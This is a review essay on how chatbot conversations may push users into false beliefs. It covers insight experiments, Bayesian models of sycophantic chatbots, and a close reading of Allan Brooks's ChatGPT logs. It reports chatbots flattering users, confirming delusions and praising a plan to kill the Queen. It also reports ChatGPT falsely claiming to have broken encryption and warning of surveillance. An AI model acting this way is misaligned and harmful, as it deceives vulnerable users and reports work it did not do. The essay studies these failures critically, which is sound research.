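In other experiments in the series, people recalled a time when they lacked control and then saw more superstitious connections and conspiracies in short scenarios. In a stock market version, participants read 24 statements about two companies. Both companies had two good reports for every bad one, but there was less information about company B. Of the participants who had read that the market was stable, 58% chose to invest in company B, compared with 25% of those who had read that it was volatile. The second group remembered an average of 5.0 bad reports about B, when there had been 4.

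These results look consistent, but each experiment had only about 25 to 50 participants. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledge this and reply that an effect must be large to reach significance in such small samples. That is true of the effect measured in the sample, but if researchers publish mainly their successes, small experiments tend to be published when chance has exaggerated the effect. The p-values are also a little worrying. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the manipulation did nothing, and psychologists usually want it below 0.05.) Nine of the ten main comparisons had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and the one for the empty pictures was 0.09. If the true effects were as large as they appeared, a few of the p-values should have been far smaller.

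Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments and found no effect of threatening people's sense of control on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to detect an agent behind events. In their Bayesian analyses, the hypothesis of no effect predicted the data better than the hypothesis of an effect. They also repeated an earlier meta-analysis of such studies and found strong evidence of publication bias. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, tested 829 people and failed to replicate a related finding that a threat to personal control strengthens belief in a controlling God.

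Remembering a bad afternoon may not make people feel less in control, and van Elk and Lodder themselves doubt that this method works. Losing a job or a marriage might still have the effect that the experiments failed to produce. But these experiments give no good reason to think that people who have lost control of their lives are especially likely to build false theories, whether or not they use a chatbot.

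### Coin tosses and paintings

Better evidence links seeing patterns in noise to belief in conspiracy theories and the supernatural. In *Connecting the dots*, Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) showed 264 Americans ten short runs of random coin tosses, such as HTHHTTTTHH, and asked them to rate each from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). People who gave higher ratings also tended to believe more in existing conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37), in a conspiracy about Red Bull that the researchers had made up (0.44), and in the supernatural (0.38). A correlation of 0.37 means that one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other.

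Another study suggests that only illusory patterns are linked to these beliefs. Some participants looked at Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, and others at Victor Vasarely's orderly geometric ones. People who saw more pattern in the Pollocks believed more in conspiracies and the supernatural, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.36. Seeing patterns in the Vasarelys was unrelated to conspiracy belief and was associated with less belief in the supernatural.

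These results are correlations, so they don't show that seeing patterns causes belief. To test that, van Prooijen and colleagues told some participants to look for a pattern in the coin tosses and use their intuition to guess the next toss. They told the others that a website had generated the sequences at random. The pattern-seekers saw more structure (4.0 against 3.3 on the seven-point scale) but did not hold stronger conspiracy or supernatural beliefs. The study did find an indirect effect, in which the instruction raised pattern perception, which in turn predicted belief. This is weak evidence because the link between pattern perception and belief is again only a correlation.

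Salim (2025), in *Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al.*, repeated this study with just over 220 people. Again, the instruction affected how much structure people saw (4.1 against 3.2) but did not raise belief. The correlations between pattern perception and belief shrank to 0.07, 0.16 and 0.11, and only the one for the Red Bull theory was statistically significant. The effect on perceived structure is less impressive than it looks, because one group had just read that the sequences were random, and some of its members may have been repeating that.

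Larger and more careful studies also find modest links. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, tested 723 people with a method that separates false alarms from difficulty detecting real patterns and from a general tendency to answer yes. Paranormal believers saw more patterns that were not there. The results for conspiracy believers were less clear, and both associations were small compared with other sources of variation. *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise* (2023), by the same two researchers, found that people who reported objects in pure noise were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories about COVID-19. A more recent study, *Associative Learning in a Conspiratorial Frame*, found no link between general conspiracy belief and blocking, in which people learn little about a new cue because an older one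 already predicts the outcome.

The tendency to see patterns therefore seems to be real, but it is a poor predictor of who will come to believe what. Beliefs can also affect how much people see patterns. In their last study, van Prooijen and colleagues changed people's belief in one conspiracy theory, and this affected how much they saw patterns in world events. For the same reason, a person who has accepted one strange idea during a long conversation might find the next coincidence more meaningful.

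### An anagram and a claim about free will

Experiments on aha moments come closer to Berkowitz's claim about guided apophenia, that people treat a conclusion as their own when they make the connection themselves. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen and colleagues gave 300 people true and false statements, some with a scrambled word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People rated a statement as more likely to be true when they had unscrambled the word, even if the statement was false.

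The 2022 experiments used fifteen claims that nobody can prove. A participant saw "Free will is a powerful ____" above the letters "oinliusl" and had 15 seconds to type the answer. The next page showed the whole claim, "Free will is a powerful illusion", and the participant rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). After that, the participant reported whether solving the anagram had brought an aha moment. A control group read and rated the complete sentences without solving anagrams.

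In the first sample of 1,500 people, the anagram group gave an average rating of 6.6, against 5.8 in the control group. Within the anagram group, claims that came with an aha moment averaged 7.2 and the others 6.4. A second sample of 1,500 gave nearly the same results. The effect is small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for the aha moments.

The aha moment comes from finding the word, not from anything to do with free will, but Laukkonen and colleagues think that people mistake it for a sign that the sentence is true. Trusting the feeling is usually sensible, since answers that arrive with a feeling of insight are more often correct than those that don't. Similar mistakes occur in memory experiments. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* suggests that people who work out a disguised word may take the aha feeling as a sign that they have seen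 the word before.

But part of the result has another explanation. The incomplete sentence was a clue to the anagram. Somebody who already thinks free will is an illusion will probably find "illusion" sooner, enjoy finding it more, and rate the claim as truer. Laukkonen and colleagues found that the most believable claims did not produce more aha moments overall, but this does not rule out differences between people responding to the same claim.

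It cannot explain the gap between people who got anagrams and people who did not, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. That comparison has a different problem, because the researchers dropped participants who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who had aha moments on none or all of the trials. In the first experiment, this removed people from the anagram group only. A later experiment with 1,564 recruits added hints and applied the same exclusions to every group. People who unscrambled the word while reading the claim still gave higher ratings, by about one point out of twelve, than people who did the anagrams after rating. But that analysis included fewer than half of the recruits.

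The most relevant comparison for the designers' claim is between anagrams that participants solved and those they failed to solve, because when they failed, the next page gave them the answer. In the first sample, claims with solved anagrams scored 7.1 and claims with unsolved ones scored 6.5. The designers would expect a difference in this direction, but participants had found only one word of a sentence that somebody else had written. Laukkonen and colleagues ask how much stronger the effect might be if the insight were relevant to the belief, and mention QAnon as a possible case, but their experiments did not test this.

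### How to produce a false insight

In the 2022 anagram experiments, most aha moments came with the correct word. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022), Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues found a way to make people feel an aha moment for a wrong answer. Each participant studied ten words on one theme, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved four anagrams. One looked very much like a scrambled "gardener", but its letters spelled "endanger". The participant typed an answer, said whether it had come with an aha moment and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 10.

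The 150 students gave a wrong answer and had an aha moment about it on 37% of trials with these misleading anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% for the other kinds of anagram.

A second experiment tested the themed list and the look-alike letters separately and together. False insights occurred on 24% of the misleading trials with both, 12% with the themed list and randomly scrambled letters, 7% with look-alike letters after an unrelated list, and 9% with neither. Only the combination clearly raised the rate. Q's hint about owls and horned skulls also combined an idea with material that seemed to fit it. A chatbot could supply the idea in one reply and the ambiguous detail in another, without making a false statement in either.

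False insights felt slightly weaker than correct ones, with average strengths of 5.8 and 6.1 in the first experiment and 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. Such small average differences would hardly help a person tell whether a particular insight was false.

People report aha moments even when they have failed to solve a problem and somebody shows them the solution, as Wiley and Miller (2026) point out in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*. They argue that people infer an aha moment from several cues, including pleasure and how easily an answer comes. In their study, 377 students worked on matchstick and coin puzzles, and the strongest aha ratings came from people whose first move was correct, not from those who had to rethink the problem. If they are right, a chatbot that explains everything clearly and pleasantly could produce much the same feeling as one that leaves the last step to the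 user.

### Seconds, months and repetition

Aha moments are brief, while the beliefs in delusional spirals can last for weeks. Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether timing matters by having some participants wait ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim. With the delay, the effect vanished, as claims after an aha moment averaged 6.2 and other claims 6.0. Without it, the averages were 7.5 and 6.6.

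The experiment shows that an aha moment does not make a claim seem truer if the claim appears ten seconds later. It does not show that the feeling of truth lasts less than ten seconds, because the delay was not the only change. These participants also solved the anagram without seeing the unfinished sentence, so they never used their answer to complete the claim. More importantly, nobody rated the same claim twice, so the experiment did not test whether a claim that seems truer after an aha moment still seems truer the next day.

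*The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who recorded their most creative idea every evening for two weeks, rated it from 1 to 7, and rated it again six months later. The writers' ratings of ideas that came with an aha moment fell from 5.1 to 4.6, while their ratings of other ideas rose from 4.0 to 4.3, so most of the original gap disappeared. The physicists' ratings of their aha ideas rose from 4.0 to 4.5. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists' aha moments are a better guide to quality because physicists can check an idea against a correct answer.

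That may be so, but the writers' aha ideas were also the only group with initial ratings far above the middle of the scale. Whatever the raters' profession, very high ratings tend to fall the second time and low ones tend to rise. The ratings also measured creativity, not truth. Still, the study provides no evidence that an aha moment fixes an opinion permanently.

Repetition has longer-lasting effects. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, review a large body of research in which people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. Researchers have found this effect even for highly implausible statements and ones that contradict what people know, and after a delay of a month. A moment of insight might therefore get an idea accepted just long enough for somebody to start repeating it, though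 no experiment described here has tested insight and repetition together.

### When the chatbot confirms the user's connection

Suppose a chatbot remarks that two important events in a user's life fell on the same date and asks what the user makes of this. The user decides that it is a sign. Within seconds, while the connection still feels like a discovery, the chatbot agrees that this fits. The idea is now in the transcript, so the chatbot can return to it in later replies, and the user reads it again each time.

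The anagram experiments suggest that a user in such an exchange can easily mistake the chatbot's agreement that a connection fits for confirmation that the conclusion is correct. "Illusion" was the right word, and the dates do match, but neither fact makes the larger claim true.

All this is extrapolation, because nobody in the anagram studies was talking to a partner who agreed with them. Rule-finding tasks done with a chatbot test part of it. A direct test would use a harmless false claim, for instance that two invented scientists had secretly worked together. Half the volunteers would get clues from the chatbot and make the connection themselves. The other half would get the same clues but read the connection in the chatbot's reply, in words copied from a volunteer who had found it. The chatbot would then confirm the claim, stay neutral or point out a weakness. Everyone would rate the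 claim immediately, a day later and a month later, and perhaps bet a small sum on it. Some volunteers would also see the claim repeated between ratings.

If agreement is what matters, confirmation should raise belief by the same amount whoever made the connection. A much larger rise in people who found the connection themselves would support the explanation that stresses the exchange. A questionnaire about unusual beliefs beforehand would show how much depends on the person. The clues would have to be easy enough for nearly everyone to solve, and the analysis would have to include those who failed. Otherwise, the volunteers left in the discovery group might be those most inclined to believe the claim anyway.

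The experiment would also need to be large. Researchers need about 400 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and considerably more to compare the effect of confirmation between finders and non-finders. At the end, the researchers would have to tell everyone that the scientists never existed, and one or two volunteers might not believe this, judging by the replies to the survey on *Sanningen om Marika*.

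## Formal models of how dialogue can raise false belief

Several research groups have tried to model mathematically how small pushes in a long conversation could add up to a firm false belief. Such models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and so which assumptions are worth arguing about, but they can't show what happens in real conversations.

### Four facts out of ten

Most of these models use Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for changing a belief in proportion to the evidence. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false gives it odds of 1 to 1. If they then learn a fact that would be twice as likely to turn up if the claim were true as if it were false, they multiply the odds by 2, which gives 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. An equally strong fact against the claim would halve the odds, returning them to 1 to 1.

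Suppose ten true facts of this strength bear on the claim, four for it and six against. Someone who starts from even odds and learns all ten ends up at odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Someone who starts from even odds but learns only the four favorable facts, and takes them for a fair sample, ends up at 16 to 1, or 94%.

The second person's mistake was about how the facts had reached them. They heard nothing false and did the arithmetic correctly. If they had known that somebody went through ten facts and passed on every favorable one, they would have inferred from hearing only four that the other six were unfavorable, and they too would have arrived at 20%.

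### A user who trusts the chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, extends this idea to a whole conversation. A simulated user considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts by giving each answer a 50% probability. In the simulation, vaccines are safe.

In each round, the user first states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so about 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two facts about vaccines, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot makes the single report, true or false, that will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated. Finally,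 the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The model's main parameter, π, is the probability that the chatbot behaves sycophantically in a given round. In those rounds, it supports whichever opinion the user expresses. Suppose a user voices doubts about the flu shot on a day with two true headlines, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and one about a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely reports that the study found a link.

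Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a rise over time in the user's belief in the false answer. They call it catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of that answer within 100 rounds. Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so reaching 99% takes twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that the user ever reaches 99% is below 1%.

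Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when π was only 0.1, and at a π of 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. When π is 1, the reports carry no information about vaccines, so users have no better reason to become certain of the truth than of the falsehood. They drift towards one or the other depending mostly on which opinions they happened to voice early on.

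Another simulated chatbot made up reports at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. A random falsehood is as likely to weaken the user's current opinion as to strengthen it, whereas a sycophantic one strengthens it.

### True statements only, and a user who has been warned

The next simulation tested a remedy by letting the chatbot report only true facts, though it could still choose which ones. There were fewer spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline at 0.1.

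The model's settings show why this remedy falls short. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact in 40% of rounds. When a user has voiced the false opinion, a chatbot that always picks the more agreeable of two true facts can support that opinion unless both facts point towards the truth, so it does this in 64% of rounds. When π is above about 0.42, a user who is already nearly sure of the false answer hears more true facts for it than against it.

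It is hard to say whether real chatbots are above that line. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. But Batista and Griffiths report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that the models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases and switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the more flattering of two true facts.

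Another remedy is to warn users. The informed user in the model knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic, which is π. This user first treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the vaccines at the same time. If the reports always match the user's own opinions, the user stops trusting them and stays near 50% on the vaccine question.

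The warning greatly reduced the rate of spirals. The trade news site PPC Land notes that the chart of spiral rates goes up to only 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for uninformed users. The rate was still significantly above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, but it fell at 0.6 and above because constant flattery is easy to detect. With both remedies, the rate was above the baseline at values of 0.2 and higher. Oddly, informed users spiralled more often with the truthful chatbot than with the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of true facts is harder to notice than invention.

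The paper concludes that even an ideal reasoner who has been warned remains vulnerable. This is correct, but probability theory limits how vulnerable. Someone who starts from even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot picks its replies will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The simulated users who spiral half the time are ideal reasoners except that they are certain the chatbot is impartial. The paper fairly points out that a tiny percentage of a billion users is still a lot of people. But the model does not easily explain why Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks kept spiraling after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. A simulated user with such suspicions would almost never have spiraled.

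### More theories, and a tipping point

The user in that model chooses between only two answers, while Batista and Griffiths allow any number of hypotheses. Their user picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to how strongly they believe it and tells the chatbot, which produces examples that fit it. The user then treats these examples as independent evidence.

The average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change, because the chatbot supports each one in proportion to how strongly users already believe it. But individual users become more and more certain. If 1,000 users each began by giving a false theory a 30% chance, about 300 would eventually be nearly certain of it and the other 700 nearly certain of something else. An experiment with human volunteers supported the prediction that people become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

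This result also shows how much the outcome depends on the user's initial belief. If every user initially gave a theory a one in a thousand chance of being true, about one in a thousand would come to believe it. Chandra and colleagues start their users at 50%, and they acknowledge that spirals become rarer if the user initially leans towards the truth. Few people think it is 50% likely that they are trapped in a false universe, so some other process has to make such an idea plausible first.

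*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a user's belief as changing continuously under the influence of feedback and the user's own tendency to drift back to a usual view. The strength of the feedback is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user loves flattery. For a user with no initial leaning, feedback has no lasting effect until it passes a threshold. Above that threshold, the undecided position becomes unstable and the user ends up favoring one of two answers. In one version of the model, the threshold is 1, and feedback of strength 2 leaves the user about 90% sure of one answer.

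Because the two strengths multiply, a user is safe if they are indifferent to flattery or if their chatbot never echoes them. Such an effect would make the exchange a separate explanation, but Ghosh and colleagues built the multiplication into their model and did not fit the model to any data. The model also predicts that weak outside evidence will barely change an entrenched belief, while evidence above a certain strength will overturn it.

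### Technological folie à deux

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot is no more sycophantic in round 100 than in round 1. Dohnány and colleagues think the chatbot's behavior changes during the loop described earlier, which they call "technological folie à deux", because the user's suspicions stay in the conversation's context.

To illustrate this, they ran 300 short conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user began by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the link in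 the other direction was slightly stronger (0.450).

These numbers show influence in both directions, but not that it would keep growing. Their product is 0.17, so a rise in paranoia that passed from one side to the other and back would return at about a sixth of its original size. For the loop to escalate without limit, paranoia would also have to persist strongly within each side's own messages. Mehta and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to real chat logs, did find such persistence, mainly on the chatbot's side. The simulation used GPT-4o-mini as user, chatbot and judge, so it is better evidence about GPT-4o-mini than about people. Dohnány and colleagues largely accept this, and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

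They expect the loop to be stronger in some people. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight. In the Bayesian model, for example, a user who treats each report as shifting the odds by a factor of 3, when the correct factor is 1.5, needs a surplus of only five misleading reports to become 99% sure, instead of twelve. Isolation may add to the problem, since lonely people may chat for longer and have fewer friends to check an idea with.

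*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name *folie à deux*. In the classic description, a person with a psychotic illness passes delusions on to a close companion who is not psychotic. A chatbot has no illness to pass on, and the current diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate disorder. The objection is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the label, because the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe would work the same way under another name. They use "belief" and "delusion" for chatbots only as shorthand for playing a role.

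### Delusions distributed across person and chatbot

*Hallucinating with AI*, by the philosopher Lucy Osler, starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend into the tools and people someone relies on. In the theory's best-known example, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook, and argue that the notebook is part of his memory. On Osler's view, a tool becomes more fully part of someone's thinking the more they trust it, the easier it is to reach and the more it adapts to them. A chatbot with a memory meets all three conditions to a high degree.

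Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot app Replika. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a type of villain from *Star Wars*. The chatbot told him it was impressed, called his plan wise and assured him it still loved him. After his arrest, clinicians judged that he had psychosis.

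Sarai replied to Chail's plans, whereas a diary would only have stored them. Osler argues that these replies made the chatbot both a tool for thinking and a "quasi-Other", which Chail experienced as a companion who shared his world. People usually rely on others to confirm what is real, as when someone asks a partner whether they can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot can seem to give this kind of confirmation even to users who know it is not a person.

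Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. The early psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler remarked that none of the patients who believed they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. Osler speculates that Chail did act because apparent confirmation from a companion may make a private belief feel shared, and therefore worth acting on. A single case can't establish this, particularly since Chail was ill and nobody knows what he would have done without Sarai.

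### Where the accounts disagree

If the Bayesian account is right, a chatbot's effect on belief depends on which facts reach the user. A warm companion and a dull search engine that reported the same facts in the same order should have the same effect. Chatbots should also make people overconfident in true beliefs about as readily as in false ones, if both seemed equally likely at the start. People who understand how a chatbot selects its replies should be nearly immune to this overconfidence.

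Dohnány and colleagues' loop predicts that the history of the conversation affects the chatbot's replies. If researchers gave a chatbot the same message after a long paranoid exchange and in a fresh chat, its reply should be more paranoid after the long exchange. The earlier conversation would make no difference to Chandra and colleagues' chatbot, because its reply depends only on the user's latest opinion and the facts it has just drawn.

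On Osler's account, identical replies should do more to sustain a delusion, and perhaps to turn it into action, when they come from a trusted companion than from a stranger. A person who loses access to the chatbot should also find the belief harder to keep up, if part of the delusion depends on it. This would not prove that the belief had literally extended beyond the person's head, since losing a persuasive friend might have the same effect. Osler accepts that readers can reject the theory of distributed cognition and still keep most of the account.

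Osler is also less hopeful about fact-checking, because much of what people tell chatbots concerns their own lives, and the chatbot may have no facts to check it against. If a user asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, the chatbot cannot check whether the inheritance exists, so it gives advice as though it does. Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model leaves this problem out, since its truthful chatbot always has true facts to draw on.

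### Theories that nobody had at the start

Chandra and colleagues deliberately model a rational user, because if a perfect reasoner can be misled, ordinary people presumably can be too. This approach can show that a danger exists, but not which human weaknesses matter most in practice. Real users may count a repeated statement as new evidence, or enjoy an idea too much to look for problems with it.

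A more serious limitation is that the question is fixed. The user in the model considers only whether vaccines are safe, from start to finish. In the logs described earlier, a conversation that began with career advice ended in plans to marry a character the chatbot was playing. Batista and Griffiths allow many hypotheses, but all of them are present from the start, and Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. These models can therefore explain how someone becomes more confident in an idea, but not where the idea came from.

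In player-led interpretation, ARG players look at the cues first and then think of a story that fits. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), an economics paper, models something close to this. A persuader can't change the facts but offers a new way to read them, and the listener adopts whichever reading makes the known facts most likely. In the paper's example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success has been the same throughout estimates a 57% chance that the next startup will succeed. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The new reading also makes the record look about five times as likely (8.3% against 1.7%), so the investor prefers it, even if it is wrong.

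The investor mistakenly gives the story full credit for fitting facts that the entrepreneur already knew when choosing it. In *Tailored Stories*, the economist Aina shows that when people adopt whichever interpretation best fits what they have seen, their final beliefs no longer have to average out to their starting beliefs. Batista and Griffiths' limit then doesn't apply, so of 1,000 users who each gave a theory a 30% chance, far more than 300 could end up believing it.

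Suppose a user notices five coincidences, each of which had an even chance of turning out the way it did. A story that predicts all five makes them 32 times more likely than chance does. If the user had thought of the story beforehand and given it a 1% chance of being true, the coincidences should raise that to 24%. But if the user and the chatbot could have made up a different story for each of the 32 possible patterns, one of them was bound to fit, and the fit is no evidence that any of them is true. A user who overlooks this and then extends the story in the same way to five more coincidences goes from 1% confidence in the story to 91%, even though neither the user nor the chatbot has said anything false or hidden any facts.

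New interpretations don't always make beliefs more extreme. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022), in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, find that when people exchange interpretations, their beliefs often end up closer to where they started. An interpretation that makes the facts look unsurprising gives people less reason to change their minds. For beliefs to spiral, each new interpretation would probably have to move the user a little and then become the starting point for the next one.

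Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners never invent stories themselves, so their model would need further changes to cover chatbot conversations. Both the user and the chatbot would need to be able to add theories to the list by building on ones already there. A new theory's initial probability would depend on how well it fits the conversation so far, perhaps with a bonus if the user thought of it, as the anagram experiments suggest. The model would also need a measure of how much the user discounts theories made up after the fact. Almost any run of coincidences could start a spiral if the user didn't discount these theories at all, while none would if the user discounted them fully.

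Researchers could estimate some of this from chat logs by counting how often each side introduces a new claim and how often the other side adopts it. They could then compare a simulated user who writes alone in a notebook with the same user writing to a chatbot. If spirals were nearly as common with the notebook, that would favor the explanation that users were already vulnerable. If spirals became common only when the chatbot could add theories of its own, making it agree less with the user would not be enough to prevent them.

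## Close readings of single conversations

A transcript can sometimes show where a user's theory came from, which the formal models cannot do because they start with a user who already has one. The best documented example is Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025, because he gave reporters his entire chat history. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* described it in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* (2025), which DT Next reprinted. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and his lawyers quoted more of the messages, some with dates and times, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025).

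Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, or about fourteen hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked it more than 50 times whether what it told him was real.

### From pi to "chronoarithmics"

On May 6, Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorizing 300 digits of pi. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. ChatGPT answered correctly and offered a diagram. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, considers this the turning point, when ChatGPT switched from straightforward answers to flattery.

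Brooks supplied the new element as a passing remark, and ChatGPT's praise made it sound like the start of something. Elan Lee's team had a similar experience in the Go Game, when an actor appeared just as they finished arranging a pile of junk. The actor's timing was a coincidence, whereas ChatGPT could encourage Brooks after every message.

Brooks then suggested a vague idea about mathematics and time. ChatGPT called it "revolutionary" and coined the name "chronoarithmics" for a framework in which numbers "emerge" over time instead of staying fixed. This exchange most resembles the invention of the "step-self" in The Beast, where the players had a suspicion and the designers gave it a name and an explanation.

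Around midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." Brooks had not finished high school, so ChatGPT listed people without formal degrees who had "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci.

Five days into the conversation, Brooks started calling the chatbot Lawrence. Roine and colleagues think the name reflected the personality he perceived in it. Hill and Freedman trace the name to his friends' old joke that he would get rich some day and employ a British butler called Lawrence. If they are right, Brooks supplied the chatbot's persona and, with it, a role for himself as the man who gets rich. ChatGPT then suggested uses for the framework in logistics, astronomy, quantum physics and cryptography.

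### The encryption claim

Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. When these made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks lacked the expertise to check. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper and was not persuaded. He said that they mixed the precise mathematical meanings of terms with looser ones.

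In an ARG, solving a puzzle unlocks the next part of the story, and this supposed success did the same for Brooks. But players can get a game's puzzle wrong. In I Love Bees, the ringing payphones ended the theories about constellations and Chinese restaurants. The report that Brooks's theory had passed its test came from the program that had helped build it.

Just before 3 a.m. on May 13, a week after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether the chatbot was "stuck in some role playing loop" and whether the discovery existed only in their conversation. The chatbot denied this in a bold heading, according to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint, which reproduces the reply. It told him that he had cracked 1024-bit keys and that his struggles with the code proved the work was real.

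The makers of The Beast made a similar denial when they flashed "This is not a game" in a television commercial. Players could enjoy that line as part of the performance, but Brooks was asking in earnest, and his answer came from the chatbot, the only other participant in the conversation.

Simple agreement does not explain this reply well. Brooks had just suggested that the discovery might be imaginary. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model supports whatever opinion the user has just expressed, so it would have supported his doubt. ChatGPT contradicted him and defended the story they had already built. It may still have been flattering him, since this was probably the answer he hoped for. But training a chatbot to disagree more often would not necessarily fix this, because ChatGPT did disagree with Brooks, but it rejected his doubt instead of the false story.

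### Warnings and surveillance

If Brooks could break encryption, the world's computer systems were in danger, and ChatGPT told him to warn people. It drafted the messages and recommended that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. Brooks used his skills as a recruiter to find people at the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other organizations. He also phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. The only person who replied was a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof.

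This resembles the real-world missions in McGonigal's games, except that no designer had prepared anything for the user to find. Another ChatGPT user, Micky Small, had the same problem more literally. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a fellow writer called Aven, and nobody came.

ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't replying because his findings were so serious. When he wondered whether he had drawn unwelcome attention, it answered that "real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable". Brooks raised the worry, and ChatGPT added the agency and the claim that surveillance was probable. ARG players have explained away silence without a chatbot's help, as Lee's team did when a stranger ignored their chanting.

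On May 19, Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing "some sort of mania". ChatGPT replied with a list of reasons why he was not delusional, including that he had asked for peer review and expert opinion, so his attempts to check the theory became evidence that he didn't need to. Meanwhile, ChatGPT proposed more inventions, including a levitation machine and a way to talk to animals, and generated a picture of a force-field vest that Brooks told a friend would cost $400 to build.

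### The second chatbot

Brooks kept writing to experts because he wanted a qualified person to judge the work. He asked ChatGPT again whether it could all be a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then described the discoveries to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks went back to ChatGPT, and after a long argument it agreed that the story was false.

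To test whether Gemini was simply more skeptical than ChatGPT, Hill and Freedman gave excerpts from the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they entered the conversation. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day. Both chatbots confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

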